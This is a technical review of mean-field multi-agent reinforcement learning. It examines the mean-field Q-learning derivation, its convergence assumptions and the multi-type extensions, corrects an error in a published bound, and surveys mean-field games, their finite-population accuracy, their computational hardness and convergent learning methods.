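Suppose that agent i has n neighbours, the agents that affect it directly. Yang and colleagues assume that its Q-function is an average of pairwise terms,

Q_i(s, a) = (1/n) Σ_j q_i(s, a_i, a_j),

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. They write each action as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere, so the average of the neighbours' vectors, the mean action ā_i, lists the fraction of neighbours taking each action.

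Let δ_j = a_j − ā_i be the deviation of neighbour j from this average. A Taylor expansion around ā_i gives

q_i(s, a_i, a_j) = q_i(s, a_i, ā_i) + ∇q_i · δ_j + ½ δ_jᵀH_jδ_j,

where H_j contains the second derivatives of q_i at some point between ā_i and a_j. The deviations sum to zero, so averaging over the neighbours removes the middle term. Dropping the last term as well leaves the mean-field approximation,

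Q_i(s, a) ≈ q_i(s, a_i, ā_i).

If L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of q_i, each δ_jᵀH_jδ_j lies between −2L and 2L, and the total error is at most L. This bound does not shrink as n grows, but Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel.

The saving is large. Twenty neighbours with five actions each have about 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions but only 10,626 possible mean actions.

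### The learning rule on a small grid

After each step, agent i observes its reward r_i, the next state s′ and its neighbours' actions, and updates its estimate:

Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i) + α[r_i + γ v_i(s′)].

Here α is the learning rate, and v_i(s′) is the expected value of Q_i in the next state if all agents follow their current policies. The agent chooses actions with a Boltzmann policy,

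π_i(a_i | s, ā_i) = exp(Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q_i(s, b, ā_i)/τ),

where b runs over its possible actions. At a high temperature τ the choice is almost random, and as τ approaches zero the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value. (The 2018 paper prints a minus sign in front of Q, which would favour the worst action. Later papers drop it.) All agents move at once, so each one responds to the mean action of the previous round. Their choices produce new mean actions, to which they respond in the next round.

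Yang and colleagues illustrate the update with nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid whose edges wrap around, so that each agent has four neighbours. The game has no state. Each agent chooses up or down, and its reward is the number of neighbours that make the same choice, minus two. Each agent's Q-table has ten entries, one for each combination of its own action and the share of neighbours going up, whereas a table over the joint actions of the agent and its neighbours would have 32.

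Suppose that an agent and all its neighbours go down, that its current estimate for this case is 0.82, and that α is 0.1. The new estimate is

0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) = 0.938.

(The paper's caption labels the action "up", but the reward of 2 is for "down".) Each further visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 2.

In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. The agent stores its experiences, including the mean actions, and trains the network on random samples of them. Yang and colleagues also give an actor-critic version. In both versions, the size of the mean action does not depend on the number of agents.

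### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating alone. They assume first that agents try every state-action combination infinitely often and that rewards are bounded. Second, they assume that exploration never stops but the policies become greedy in the limit, which for a Boltzmann policy means τ falls to zero.

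Assumption 3 is much stronger. It concerns stage games, the one-shot games whose payoffs are the current Q-values in a state. Every stage game that arises during training must have an equilibrium that either gives every agent its highest possible payoff or is a saddle point, where no agent would be worse off if the others deviated.

The condition comes from Nash Q-learning, in which agents keep Q-functions over joint actions and update them as if every agent played an equilibrium of the stage game. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a lemma in the original convergence proof and proposed stronger assumptions. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that the condition must hold for all the intermediate Q-values, which they consider extremely unlikely and hard to check in advance. They also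 find it hard to think of natural games that satisfy it, other than zero-sum and common-payoff games.

Learning can converge without this condition. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) tested two grid games whose stage games violated it. Learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Yang and colleagues also report that their method converges in practice without Assumption 3.

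Another problem with the mean-field proof is that it requires τ to exceed half the Lipschitz constant of Q with respect to the mean action, to show that the agents' responses settle down, but the second assumption sends τ to zero. In the grid game, if a share m of the neighbours goes up, going up is worth 4m − 2 and going down is worth 2 − 4m. The Lipschitz constant is 4, so the threshold is 2. When τ is above 2, the only steady outcome is that every agent goes up half the time. At τ = 1, agents that all start with the same lean in one direction end up going that way about 98% of the time, so the outcome depends on their initial lean.

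Agents do equally well here whether they all go up or all go down, but a larger grid also has worse equilibria. If one wide band of agents goes up and the rest go down, the agents along the border have three matching neighbours and earn 1 instead of 2, yet none of them gains by switching alone. Nash Q-learning computes equilibria and could select the best one, whereas mean-field Q-learning only responds to the latest averages and can get stuck in this pattern.

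### Averaging is exact once the pairwise form holds

The Taylor expansion makes averaging look like the approximate step, but it costs nothing. For a fixed state and a fixed action of agent i, the pairwise function has only |A| values, one for each action u of the neighbour. Since a_j is one-hot,

q(a_j) = Σ_u a_j(u) q(u),

which is linear in a_j. Averaging over the neighbours gives

(1/n) Σ_j q(a_j) = Σ_u ā(u) q(u).

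This is exact for any number of neighbours. In the grid game, for example, a matching neighbour is worth 2 and any other −2, and the average of four such terms gives the listed rewards.

The remainder appears because Taylor's theorem requires q to be defined between the one-hot vectors, where no action exists. Its size depends on how we extend q to those points. For example, if a neighbour's action x is either 0 or 1 and its value equals x, then both x and x² give the correct values. If half the neighbours choose each action, the true average value is 1/2. At the mean action, x gives 1/2 but x² gives 1/4, regardless of the number of neighbours. With x², all the remainders have the same sign, so they never cancel. The error bound therefore measures the curvature of an arbitrary extension rather than any property of the agents.

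The derivation's pairwise form excludes effects that need several neighbours at once, such as an attack that does damage only if two enemies take part. It also uses the same function q_i for every neighbour, so a neighbour's effect cannot depend on its identity or state.

Exchangeability does not guarantee this last property, because it allows swapping two agents' states and actions together, not their actions alone. An exact summary would have to average over state-action pairs instead of actions, as with the machines in warm and comfortable rooms.

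The algorithm is more general than its derivation because a table or neural network that takes ā as an input need not be linear in it. For a fixed number of neighbours, it can represent any function of how many of them take each action, including the damage from a double attack. Mean-field Q-learning requires that, given the state and the agent's own action, the other agents' actions matter only through these counts.

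### One mean action per subpopulation

When neighbours differ in kind, one average can mix actions with opposite effects. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) therefore sorts the neighbours into K subpopulations, called types, and gives the Q-function one mean action for each: Q_i(s, a_i, ā_1, …, ā_K). The update and the policy are otherwise the same. In the basic version, the agents know the subpopulations in advance.

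The derivation replaces pairs with tuples that contain one neighbour from each subpopulation:

Q_i(s, a) = (1/X) Σ_g q_i(s, a_i, a_g1, …, a_gK),

where X is the number of tuples and a_gk is the action of the member of tuple g that belongs to subpopulation k. Placeholder agents fill the gaps if the subpopulations have different sizes. Expanding around the K means again removes the first-order terms. The tuples appear only in the derivation, and the algorithm never forms them.

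Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 of the paper bound how far actions lie from the averages that replace them. Suppose there are two subpopulations, with n₁ and n₂ of the N agents. Let ε_k bound the average distance between an agent's action and the mean of its subpopulation k, and let α_k be the distance between that mean and the overall mean. With a single overall mean, the average deviation is at most

(n₁/N)(ε₁ + α₁) + (n₂/N)(ε₂ + α₂).

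Using a separate mean for each type removes the α terms. With equal numbers of archers and foot soldiers, if all the archers shoot and all the foot soldiers advance, the average deviation falls from about 0.71 to zero. But a smaller deviation does not always mean a smaller error in the Q-function. If each action has the same effect on agent i whoever takes it, and the pairwise form holds, one overall mean is already exact.

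Theorem 3.3 uses the deviations to bound the error. Let δ be the vector that stacks the K deviations in a tuple, and let ε bound the average length of δ over the tuples. The stated bound is Lε/2, but its proof contains a mistake. The remainder is a weighted sum of squares, with weights between −L and L, so its size is at most L‖δ‖². The proof uses L‖δ‖ instead, which is smaller whenever δ is longer than 1.

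The repair is simple. The difference between a one-hot vector and a mean action has length at most √2, so ‖δ‖ is at most √(2K) and ‖δ‖² is at most √(2K)‖δ‖. The correct bound is therefore

(L/2) √(2K) ε = Lε√(K/2).

For two subpopulations this is Lε, twice the printed value.

The printed bound can fail, as a small example shows. Three pairs of partners choose among three actions, and a pair earns 1 if its members agree. Both members of the first pair choose action 1, both members of the second choose action 2, and both members of the third choose action 3, so the average reward is 1. The dot product of the partners' action vectors equals this reward and can also be evaluated at mean actions, with L = 1. The mean action of the first partners and that of the second partners are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and their dot product is 1/3, so the error is 2/3. Each pair's δ has length 1.155. The printed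 bound is 0.577, which is below the error, and the corrected bound is 1.155.

Theorem 3.4 uses the incorrect constant to bound how far the final Q-values can be from the Nash Q-values. It also needs Assumption 3, and its bound includes constants from the convergence proof that nobody can compute from the game alone.

### Partners that the averages cannot see

Separate averages fail if agents have fixed partners. Suppose there are two pairs, each with one agent from subpopulation 1 and one from subpopulation 2. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the score is the fraction of pairs whose partners make the same choice.

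| First pair | Second pair | Mean of subpopulation 1 | Mean of subpopulation 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

No function of the two means can return both scores. Predicting 1/2 minimises the worst-case error, but that error is still 1/2, and adding more pairs with the same patterns does not reduce it.

The tuple form holds exactly in this example, so this time the loss comes from the averaging. The reward of a pair is linear in each partner's action separately but contains products of the two. If W(u, v) is the reward for actions u and v, the error of using the means is

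(1/X) Σ_g (a_g1 − ā_1)ᵀ W (a_g2 − ā_2).

This is a covariance between the partners' actions, and the averages discard it.

Exchangeability within subpopulations rules such partnerships out. Swapping the actions of the two agents in subpopulation 2 turns the first row of the table into the second and changes the score from 1 to 0, so these agents are not exchangeable. If they were, no reassignment of partners would change the score, and it would equal its own average over all reassignments. In that average, every agent of subpopulation 1 meets every agent of subpopulation 2 equally often, which gives

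(1/X²) Σ_g Σ_h q(a_g1, a_h2) = Σ_u Σ_v ā_1(u) ā_2(v) q(u, v).

The right-hand side depends only on the means, so the averages are exact. The same argument works for K subpopulations. In the example, rewarding agreement between all possible partners instead of fixed ones would give a score of 1/2 in both rows.

Exchangeable actions do not need the tuple form, since the means and sizes of the subpopulations determine how many agents take each action. An example by Subramanian and colleagues shows this, although they use it for another purpose. In it, each agent spins up or down and loses 2 if its spin matches those of both its right and lower neighbours. Otherwise, it gains 2 if its spin matches those of both its left and upper neighbours, and nothing if it does not.

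Suppose the agent and its left and upper neighbours spin up, and of the other two neighbours, one spins up and one spins down. The tuple form would give 0, the average of −2 and 2, but the actual reward is 2. A table with one entry for each pair of counts can represent this reward correctly.

Subramanian and colleagues give an example in which a single mean fails. In two rounds out of three, the left and upper neighbours spin up and the other two spin down, so the agent should spin up. In the third round all four are reversed, and it should spin down. Two of the four neighbours spin up in every round, so the single mean is the same in both cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's estimated value of spinning up is 0.2, 0.38 and 0.142 after the three rounds. The estimate stays positive, so the agent keeps spinning up and is wrong every third round. Using a separate mean for each pair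 of neighbours gives the two cases different entries in the Q-table.

### Experiments with one average

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three environments. In the first, the Gaussian squeeze, N agents each pick an integer from 0 to 9, and they all want to maximise

G(x) = x exp(−(x − 400)²/200²),

where x is the sum of their choices. With 100 agents, every method did well, including independent Q-learners that ignore each other's actions. With 500 and 1,000 agents, both mean-field methods learned to choose well while the four other methods learned nothing.

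The 100-agent case was hardly a test, because agents choosing at random already total 450 on average, close to the best total of about 445, and their expected reward is about 98% of the maximum. With 500 agents, random choices total about 2,250, which gives a reward below 10⁻³⁰, so the agents have to learn that nearly all of them should pick small numbers. One of the methods that failed was an actor-critic algorithm whose critic sees every action separately, so averaging the actions seems to have made learning easier as well as shortening the input. But this success does not support the pairwise assumption, because G is not a sum of pairwise terms. The average works here because an agent's own action and the mean of all the others determine the total.

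The second environment was the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, on a 20 × 20 grid. Each agent is a spin that earns more when it points the same way as its nearest neighbours. At low temperatures most spins line up, and above a critical temperature the order disappears. Mean-field Q-learning nearly reproduced the results of a conventional simulation, including the critical temperature of about 1.2. The rewards are exactly pairwise, so the experiment tested the learning process but not the approximation.

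The third was a battle between two armies of 64 agents in a grid world. An agent received a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for hitting one, with small penalties for moving, missing and being hit. Each algorithm trained for 2,000 rounds against copies of itself, and then the trained armies fought each other for another 2,000. Mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, and the mean-field actor-critic beat an ordinary actor-critic. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic, so in this game the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic apparently mattered more than whether agents saw the mean action. The ranking was the same with armies of 8, 144 and 256.

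### Experiments with known subpopulations

Subramanian and colleagues built their games on the same software. Multi Team Battle has four teams of 72 agents. A kill earns 80, 90 or 100 points depending on the victim's team, so each team earns the most by attacking one particular opponent. Each algorithm first trained for 2,000 episodes against three copies of itself with slightly different rewards. Then four teams, each trained with a different algorithm, fought 1,000 games, and the team with the most survivors won. Subramanian and colleagues repeated every experiment 50 times.

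Q-learning with one mean per team won 60% of the games against opponents that used Q-learning with a single mean, the mean-field actor-critic and independent Q-learning. During training it also converged faster and earned the highest rewards, although it had no advantage for the first hundred episodes or so because the agents were still exploring and the teams behaved alike.

The 60% may overstate the benefit. Each algorithm controlled the same team in every game, and the multi-mean team's favourite target was the team trained with the mean-field actor-critic, the weakest of the four in training. Subramanian and colleagues rotated the algorithms between teams for fairness in a later game, but not in this one. The higher training rewards do not have this problem, because each algorithm trained only against copies of itself.

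Battle-Gathering adds food, worth 80 points, that the teams also compete for. The algorithm with separate means converged after about 1,500 episodes, compared with about 1,800 for the others, and again won the most games. In both games, separate means let an agent distinguish an attack by a teammate from one by an enemy. The results show that this information helps, but the experiments do not test whether agents within a team are exchangeable, since an agent's position on the battlefield also matters.

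### Neighbourhoods that leave out relevant agents

*Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) argues that the pairwise form can cause large errors. Its test problem is a company whose employees act in their own interest, act in the group's interest or balance the two. Each employee receives an individual reward and a group reward that depends on everyone's actions.

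In a small example, four employees are linked in a ring. Splitting the group reward into terms for linked pairs yields a joint action that earns 12, while using the actions of all four yields one that earns 13.

He and colleagues then trained up to 100 agents on five networks. They compared the mean action of an agent's neighbours with exact counts of the actions of all agents, using two actor-critic algorithms. The counts always led to the optimal policy. These are the values the agents reached:

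| Agents | Counts | Mean, fully connected | Mean, lattice | Mean, circle | Mean, star | Mean, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3,180 | 3,180 | 2,820 | 2,700 | 1,740 | 1,620 |
| 100 | 11,910 | 11,910 | 9,450 | 9,960 | 6,120 | 6,000 |

When every agent is connected to every other, the mean action is the counts divided by the number of agents, and it performs equally well. The losses on the other networks come from the agents that the average leaves out. The group reward depends on the whole company regardless of the network, but in a star network most agents see only the one at the centre. The experiment therefore shows the danger of choosing too small a neighbourhood and is not evidence against averaging. One advantage of the smaller neighbourhoods was that the mean-field versions converged in 43% fewer episodes on average.

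### Reweighting neighbours and allowing for idle agents

Recent work has kept the pairwise form but changed the average. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give more weight to neighbours that matter more. For each neighbour j, the agent asks how its own policy would change if the mean action were replaced by a_j. The weight of neighbour j is proportional to

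KL(π_i(· | s, ā), π_i(· | s, a_j)) + ε,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large ε makes the weights equal and brings back the ordinary mean.

Ma and colleagues trained their agents in battles of 64 against 64, then tested them without retraining in larger battles against ordinary mean-field agents trained at those larger sizes. The 64-agentדtrained teams won nearly all battles of 100 against 100 and 32% of those of 400 against 400. Random weights did worse than equal weights, so the gain did not come from randomness in the weights.

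This formula always gives the same weight to two neighbours that take the same action. Given the state and the current policy, the ordinary mean action therefore determines the weighted one. The weighted mean adds no information about which neighbour took which action, so it cannot solve the partner problem. The improvement must come from emphasising influential actions that a plain average dilutes, which may matter more in a large crowd. *Bi-level Mean Field* (2025), which regroups the agents dynamically, also assumes pairwise terms.

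*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Yang, 2026; not the Yang of the 2018 paper) points out that the mean action is undefined when some agents are idle, and that substituting their last actions introduces a bias that does not vanish in large populations. If "idle" were added as an extra action, the average would still not show which states the idle agents are in. Yang instead uses the fraction of agents in each state, which is always defined. A formula predicts the next fractions by combining the transitions of the agents that act with those of the agents that wait.

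Yang proves that an equilibrium computed this way is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the finite game, with epsilon of order 1/√N. The theorem requires that transitions depend only weakly on the crowd and, roughly, that crowding makes a state less attractive. In one experiment, 100 agents chose among five resources that lose value as they become crowded. The average reward stayed between 1.109 and 1.158 whether the agents chose one at a time, in batches or all at once. Agents following a greedy rule that ignored future arrivals earned 1.107 when they chose one at a time, but only 0.5 when they all chose at once and picked the same resource.

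In a second experiment, agents repeatedly joined queues for servers. With 50 agents, the learned policy earned 8.29 per agent, compared with 6.38 for the greedy rule. With 150 agents, the advantage fell to 10%. Neither experiment included another mean-field method. The theory covers a single exchangeable population, and Yang leaves the extension to several subpopulations to future work.

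## Self-interested agents in several subpopulations: equilibrium in the mean-field limit

In mean-field Q-learning, self-interested agents respond to each other's latest average actions, and the convergence proof requires conditions that few games satisfy. A mean-field game instead assumes that every subpopulation is infinitely large. A single agent then has no influence on the distributions of states, so it can treat their future path as given and solve an ordinary single-agent problem. The difficulty is that this path must match the one that results when all agents respond to it.

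### The equilibrium as a fixed point

Let μ_t^k be the distribution of states in subpopulation k at time t, and let μ_t be the list of all K distributions. An agent of subpopulation k in state x that takes action u receives the reward r_k(x, u, μ_t) and moves to state y with probability P_k(y | x, u, μ_t). An equilibrium consists of a path μ_0, …, μ_H and one policy π^k for each subpopulation, and it has to pass two tests. With the path fixed, π^k must maximise the expected total reward of a representative agent of subpopulation k. And if everybody follows these policies, they must reproduce the path:

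μ_{t+1}^k(y) = Σ_x Σ_u μ_t^k(x) π_t^k(u | x) P_k(y | x, u, μ_t).

The first test involves K ordinary Markov decision processes, each with the state space of one agent. Only the path connects them.

Two groups developed mean-field games independently. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions came to them from the theory of partial differential equations, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, from control theory. The 2006 paper already has several subpopulations. Its agents belong to K classes, which differ in their dynamics and starting distributions but share one cost function. Each agent feels the average effect of all the others, and as the population grows this average becomes

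Σ_k w_k ∫ f(x, u, y) μ_t^k(dy),

where w_k is the share of subpopulation k in the whole population and f(x, u, y) is the effect of an agent in state y on one that is in state x and takes action u. Huang and colleagues define one map from a path to the best responses and another from the responses to the path that they generate. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the two maps combined.

The agents need not forecast whole distributions if rewards and transitions depend only on a summary, such as the average of some feature of the agents' states and actions. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) proves that a policy is an equilibrium if it is optimal against a fixed path of this summary and reproduces that path. The proof is by induction over time. If the distribution of states and actions is correct at one step, then the summary is correct too, so the transition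 probabilities are correct, and so is the distribution at the next step.

### Drivers and a planner

A mean-field equilibrium can give agents a worse average outcome than a planner would choose. The standard illustration is Pigou's network, a choice between two roads, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats as a mean-field game. In a version with two subpopulations, half of a city's drivers have cars and half have lorries. Crossing the bridge takes 60m minutes if a share m of all drivers uses it. The hill road takes 40 minutes by car and 70 by lorry, regardless of traffic.

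In equilibrium, all lorries and a third of the cars use the bridge. Then m is 2/3 and the crossing takes 40 minutes. The other road also takes cars 40 minutes, so car drivers are indifferent between the two, while lorry drivers prefer the bridge.

A planner who minimises the average travel time would send every car over the hills. The lorries would then cross in 30 minutes and the cars would still take 40, so the average would fall to 35. This is not an equilibrium, because any car driver could save ten minutes by switching to the bridge. The planner forbids the switch because an extra vehicle on the bridge delays the others by 30 minutes in total, on top of its own 30-minute crossing. A driver in a mean-field game ignores this delay. It is spread over infinitely many people, so it changes nobody's travel time noticeably, but together the car drivers' delays add ten minutes to each lorry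 driver's journey.

### From the limit back to finitely many agents

Suppose that the agents of a finite game all follow the equilibrium policies of the limit, and one of them considers another policy. Its possible gain is the sum of three differences:

- the value of the new policy in the finite game minus its value in the limit,
- the value of the new policy in the limit minus that of the equilibrium policy,
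- the value of the equilibrium policy in the limit minus its value in the finite game.

The second term is never positive, by the definition of an equilibrium. The other two are approximation errors, which arise because the deviating agent shifts its own subpopulation's distribution by up to 2/n_k and because chance makes the distributions fluctuate by about 1/√n_k. If rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in the distributions, both effects on the agent's total reward vanish as the subpopulations grow.

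*Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games…* (Huang, He and Krause, 2024) proves that, for K subpopulations whose members are exactly exchangeable, the equilibrium of the mean-field limit is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the finite game. Epsilon is of order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the size of the smallest subpopulation, so a large total population does not compensate for one small subpopulation. The same is true of cooperative teams whose rewards depend on fractions within subpopulations.

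The error can be smaller. With n cars and n lorries, let each car driver choose the bridge with probability 1/3. A car driver who takes the bridge adds to the traffic there, so the expected crossing time is 40 + 20/n minutes. Always taking the hill road therefore saves 20/(3n) minutes on average, which is 40 seconds for n = 10 and less than half a second for n = 1,000. This gain is of order 1/n because travel time is linear in m, so random fluctuations average out and only the driver's own contribution remains.

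Without continuity, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose that all vehicles are cars, and the bridge takes 20 minutes when fewer than half of the drivers use it and 60 minutes otherwise. If fewer than half use it, everybody wants to, and if half or more use it, nobody does.

### How many agents a long horizon needs

The constant in front of 1/√n can be enormous. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, derive an explicit bound for a single population of N agents and H time steps. Epsilon is at most of order

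(H²/√N) × (L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

where L bounds how much a difference between two distributions can grow in one step. Over 20 steps, the last factor is 57 if L is 1.1 and about a million if L is 2. If the transitions do not depend on the population at all, L is 1 and the bound becomes H³/√N, which grows only polynomially with the horizon.

Yardim and colleagues show that the exponential growth can actually occur, using a game with six states and two actions in which half the agents start on the left and half on the right. In its only equilibrium, agents choose both actions equally often, and the two sides are balanced again at every second step. In a finite population, chance imbalances grow as in the earlier cooperative example, here roughly fivefold every two steps. After on the order of log N steps, all agents are on the same side. From then on, the equilibrium policy performs poorly, and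 an agent that abandons it gains an amount proportional to H. To prevent this, N must be at least of order 2^H. Ignoring the constant, that is about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

The finite game has better policies. For long horizons, Yardim and colleagues point to one that does not change over time, and an agent can gain at most about (log N)/H per step by deviating from it. Solving the mean-field limit does not produce this policy, because the limit contains no chance imbalances for agents to respond to.

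The problem remains with discounting over an infinite horizon, where researchers often look for a stationary equilibrium, in which the distributions stay constant. If no policy can make differences between distributions grow, epsilon is of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N). Otherwise, there are games in which epsilon shrinks no faster than N to the power −log₂(1/γ). Halving epsilon in such a game takes about 96 times as many agents at γ = 0.9, and nearly 6 × 10²⁰ times as many at γ = 0.99. Motte and Pham's upper bound for cooperative problems had a similarly slow rate, but this is a lower bound, so a better analysis cannot give a faster rate for these games.

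### Finding an equilibrium can be as hard as in any game

Even when the mean-field limit is accurate, its equilibrium can be hard to compute. Yardim and colleagues prove that this problem is PPAD-complete in general, even with only two time steps and transitions that do not depend on the population. PPAD-complete problems, the hardest in the class PPAD, include finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them. For stationary equilibria, if the transitions depend on the population, even finding a distribution that a given policy leaves unchanged is PPAD-complete.

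One of the proofs uses two subpopulations in all but name. It starts from a two-player game with payoff matrices A and B and replaces each player with half of the population. An agent in the first half picks a row i and earns

Σ_j A_ij μ²(j),

where μ²(j) is the fraction of the second half that picks column j. Agents in the second half earn payoffs from B in the same way. The distribution within each half acts as a mixed strategy, so an equilibrium of the mean-field game is also one of the two-player game. Infinite subpopulations remove the dependence on the number of agents, but the strategic conflict between the subpopulations remains as hard as before. (The required accuracy is part of the input in this proof, so it does not rule out methods that are fast when a moderate accuracy is enough.)

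### When learning converges

The obvious algorithm alternates between the two maps. An ordinary reinforcement learning method finds the best responses to the current path, and a simulation of the population then produces the next path. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* attributes the popularity of mean-field games for very large populations to this simple loop, which uses the single-agent method unchanged.

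In the bridge example, however, the loop cycles. If drivers expect only lorries on the bridge, the crossing should take 30 minutes, so all the cars go there as well. The crossing then takes 60 minutes, so in the next round all the cars leave. Researchers have two main ways of preventing such cycles, and each requires its own condition.

Fictitious play has agents respond to the average of all previous rounds instead of the latest one. Each new round changes the average less than the one before, and here the expected share on the bridge settles at the equilibrium value of 2/3. This works in general if rewards are monotone, which means roughly that crowding makes a state less attractive. Suppose that the distributions enter the reward only through a term r_k(x, μ). The game is monotone if

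Σ_k w_k Σ_x [r_k(x, μ) − r_k(x, μ̃)] [μ^k(x) − μ̃^k(x)] ≤ 0

for any two lists of distributions μ and μ̃. For the drivers, the left-hand side is −60(m − m̃)².

With several subpopulations, monotonicity depends on how they affect each other. If agents in one subpopulation want to be where the other is, and agents in the other want equally strongly to avoid them, the two effects cancel and the game is monotone. If both want to meet, the sum in the monotonicity condition can be positive. Several equilibria then exist, because everyone can gather in one place or in another. Yardim and colleagues list convergence results for fictitious play and for mirror descent, which adjusts policies gradually, when rewards are monotone and transitions do not depend on the population. In a continuous-time analysis, the number of iterations grows in proportion to 1/ε.

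The other approach is regularisation, which makes agents respond smoothly instead of jumping to the best action. Under the Boltzmann policy of mean-field Q-learning, for example, each driver takes the bridge with probability 1/(1 + exp(d/τ)), where the bridge is d minutes slower than the hill road. If the expected share on the bridge changes by some amount, the actual share changes by at most 15/τ times as much. For τ above 15, the loop is therefore a contraction and converges from any starting point. But the result is biased, and at τ = 20 about 18% of lorry drivers take the hill road even though it is 30 minutes slower for them.

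Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms…*, work out how strong the coupling between K subpopulations may be. Let ℓ_k and c_k be the Lipschitz constants of subpopulation k's transitions and costs, ρ_k the strength of its regularisation and γ_k its discount factor, and define

g_k = ℓ_k [1 + c_k / (ρ_k (1 − γ_k)(1 − γ_kℓ_k/2))].

For stationary equilibria, their condition then simplifies to

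Σ_k g_k / (1 − g_k/2) < 1, with every g_k below 2.

If all subpopulations have the same constants, g must be below 2/(2K + 1). This bound is about 0.67 for one subpopulation, 0.40 for two and about 0.095 for ten, so each additional subpopulation requires weaker coupling.

Stronger regularisation reduces the second term in g_k but not the first. By definition, ℓ_k is at least 1 whenever an agent can choose between two next states with certainty, which violates the condition even for K = 1. The theorem therefore applies only to systems in which agents have limited control over their next state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so convergence is still possible in other games.

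Aydın and Başar obtain a weaker condition that holds for every finite horizon. Checking it directly would require computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with K(T − 1) rows, or 495 rows for five subpopulations and 100 steps. They replace this computation with a minimisation over one number. They also show that updating some subpopulations more often than others does not relax the condition.

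All these methods assume that each subpopulation forecasts the others correctly. Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026), in *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, drop this assumption. In their model, each subpopulation considers a set of feasible paths for some of the others and maximises its worst-case expected reward over that set. They prove that an equilibrium exists and that the possible gain from deviating falls to zero under a version of fictitious play.

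### How many samples the agents need

Huang, He and Krause ask how much data a learner needs to find an equilibrium when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner knows the rewards and has a set of candidate models, one of which is correct. To collect data, it can make all agents except one follow a reference policy, let that one deviate, and record its trajectory. This requires central control during training but not afterwards.

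The algorithm eliminates candidate models whose predictions do not match the trajectories. It needs to compare models only at the distributions that the reference policy produces, because if two models nearly agree when everybody follows an equilibrium of one of them, that policy is also nearly an equilibrium of the other. Each round either returns an approximate equilibrium or eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the algorithm needs at most log₂ N + 1 rounds for N initial candidates.

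For several subpopulations, Huang, He and Krause add a permanent label to each agent's state and treat the system as one population. An average gain of ε in this combined game could belong entirely to one subpopulation, whose agents would then each gain Kε. The learner must therefore aim for an accuracy of ε/K, which multiplies the number of samples by K². With finitely many states and actions, the number of trajectories is of order

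(K²H⁷/ε²)(1 + L_r H)² Σ_k |S_k||A_k|,

up to factors that are polynomial in the logarithm of the number of candidate models. Here L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the rewards, which are scaled so that no agent can earn more than 1 in total. The actual number of agents does not appear.

The formula is polynomial, but its values are large: for two subpopulations, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the first factor alone is four billion. The claim of efficiency also depends on the set of candidate models. Huang, He and Krause acknowledge that if the transitions can be any Lipschitz function of the distributions, the logarithm of the number of candidates may be exponential in the numbers of states and actions. Their algorithm also takes exponential time. For practical use, they propose a simpler version that considers only the equilibria of the candidate models, and they test it on a synthetic game.

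The theorem shows that an equilibrium takes few samples to identify, although it may still be hard to compute. In contrast, Huang, He and Krause prove that learning the best cooperative policy can take a number of samples exponential in |S|. To confirm a team's optimum, a learner must rule out better outcomes at every distribution the team could reach, whereas for an equilibrium it only has to rule out profitable deviations by single agents while the distributions stay fixed.

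### Teams against teams

In many conflicts, agents cooperate within their subpopulation and compete with other subpopulations. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) studies two competing teams, Blue and Red. If their state distributions are μ and ν, every Blue agent receives r(μ, ν) and every Red agent receives −r(μ, ν). Each agent sees its own state and both distributions. Blue wants a policy that maximizes its reward against the Red response that is worst for Blue.

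In the limit, the game has only two players, one planner per team. Each planner observes the two distributions and picks one rule for all members of its team. Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras showed in earlier work that this rule is also nearly optimal in finite teams. Blue's worst-case reward under the rule is within order 1/√n of the best that any Blue policy could guarantee, where n is the size of the smaller team. The comparison includes Blue and Red policies that give every agent a different rule.

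To learn such rules, Jeloka and colleagues adapt proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each team has one actor, which takes an agent's state and the two distributions as input, and one critic, which takes only the distributions. These are enough for the critic because the reward depends only on the distributions and teammates share a rule. Both teams train at the same time.

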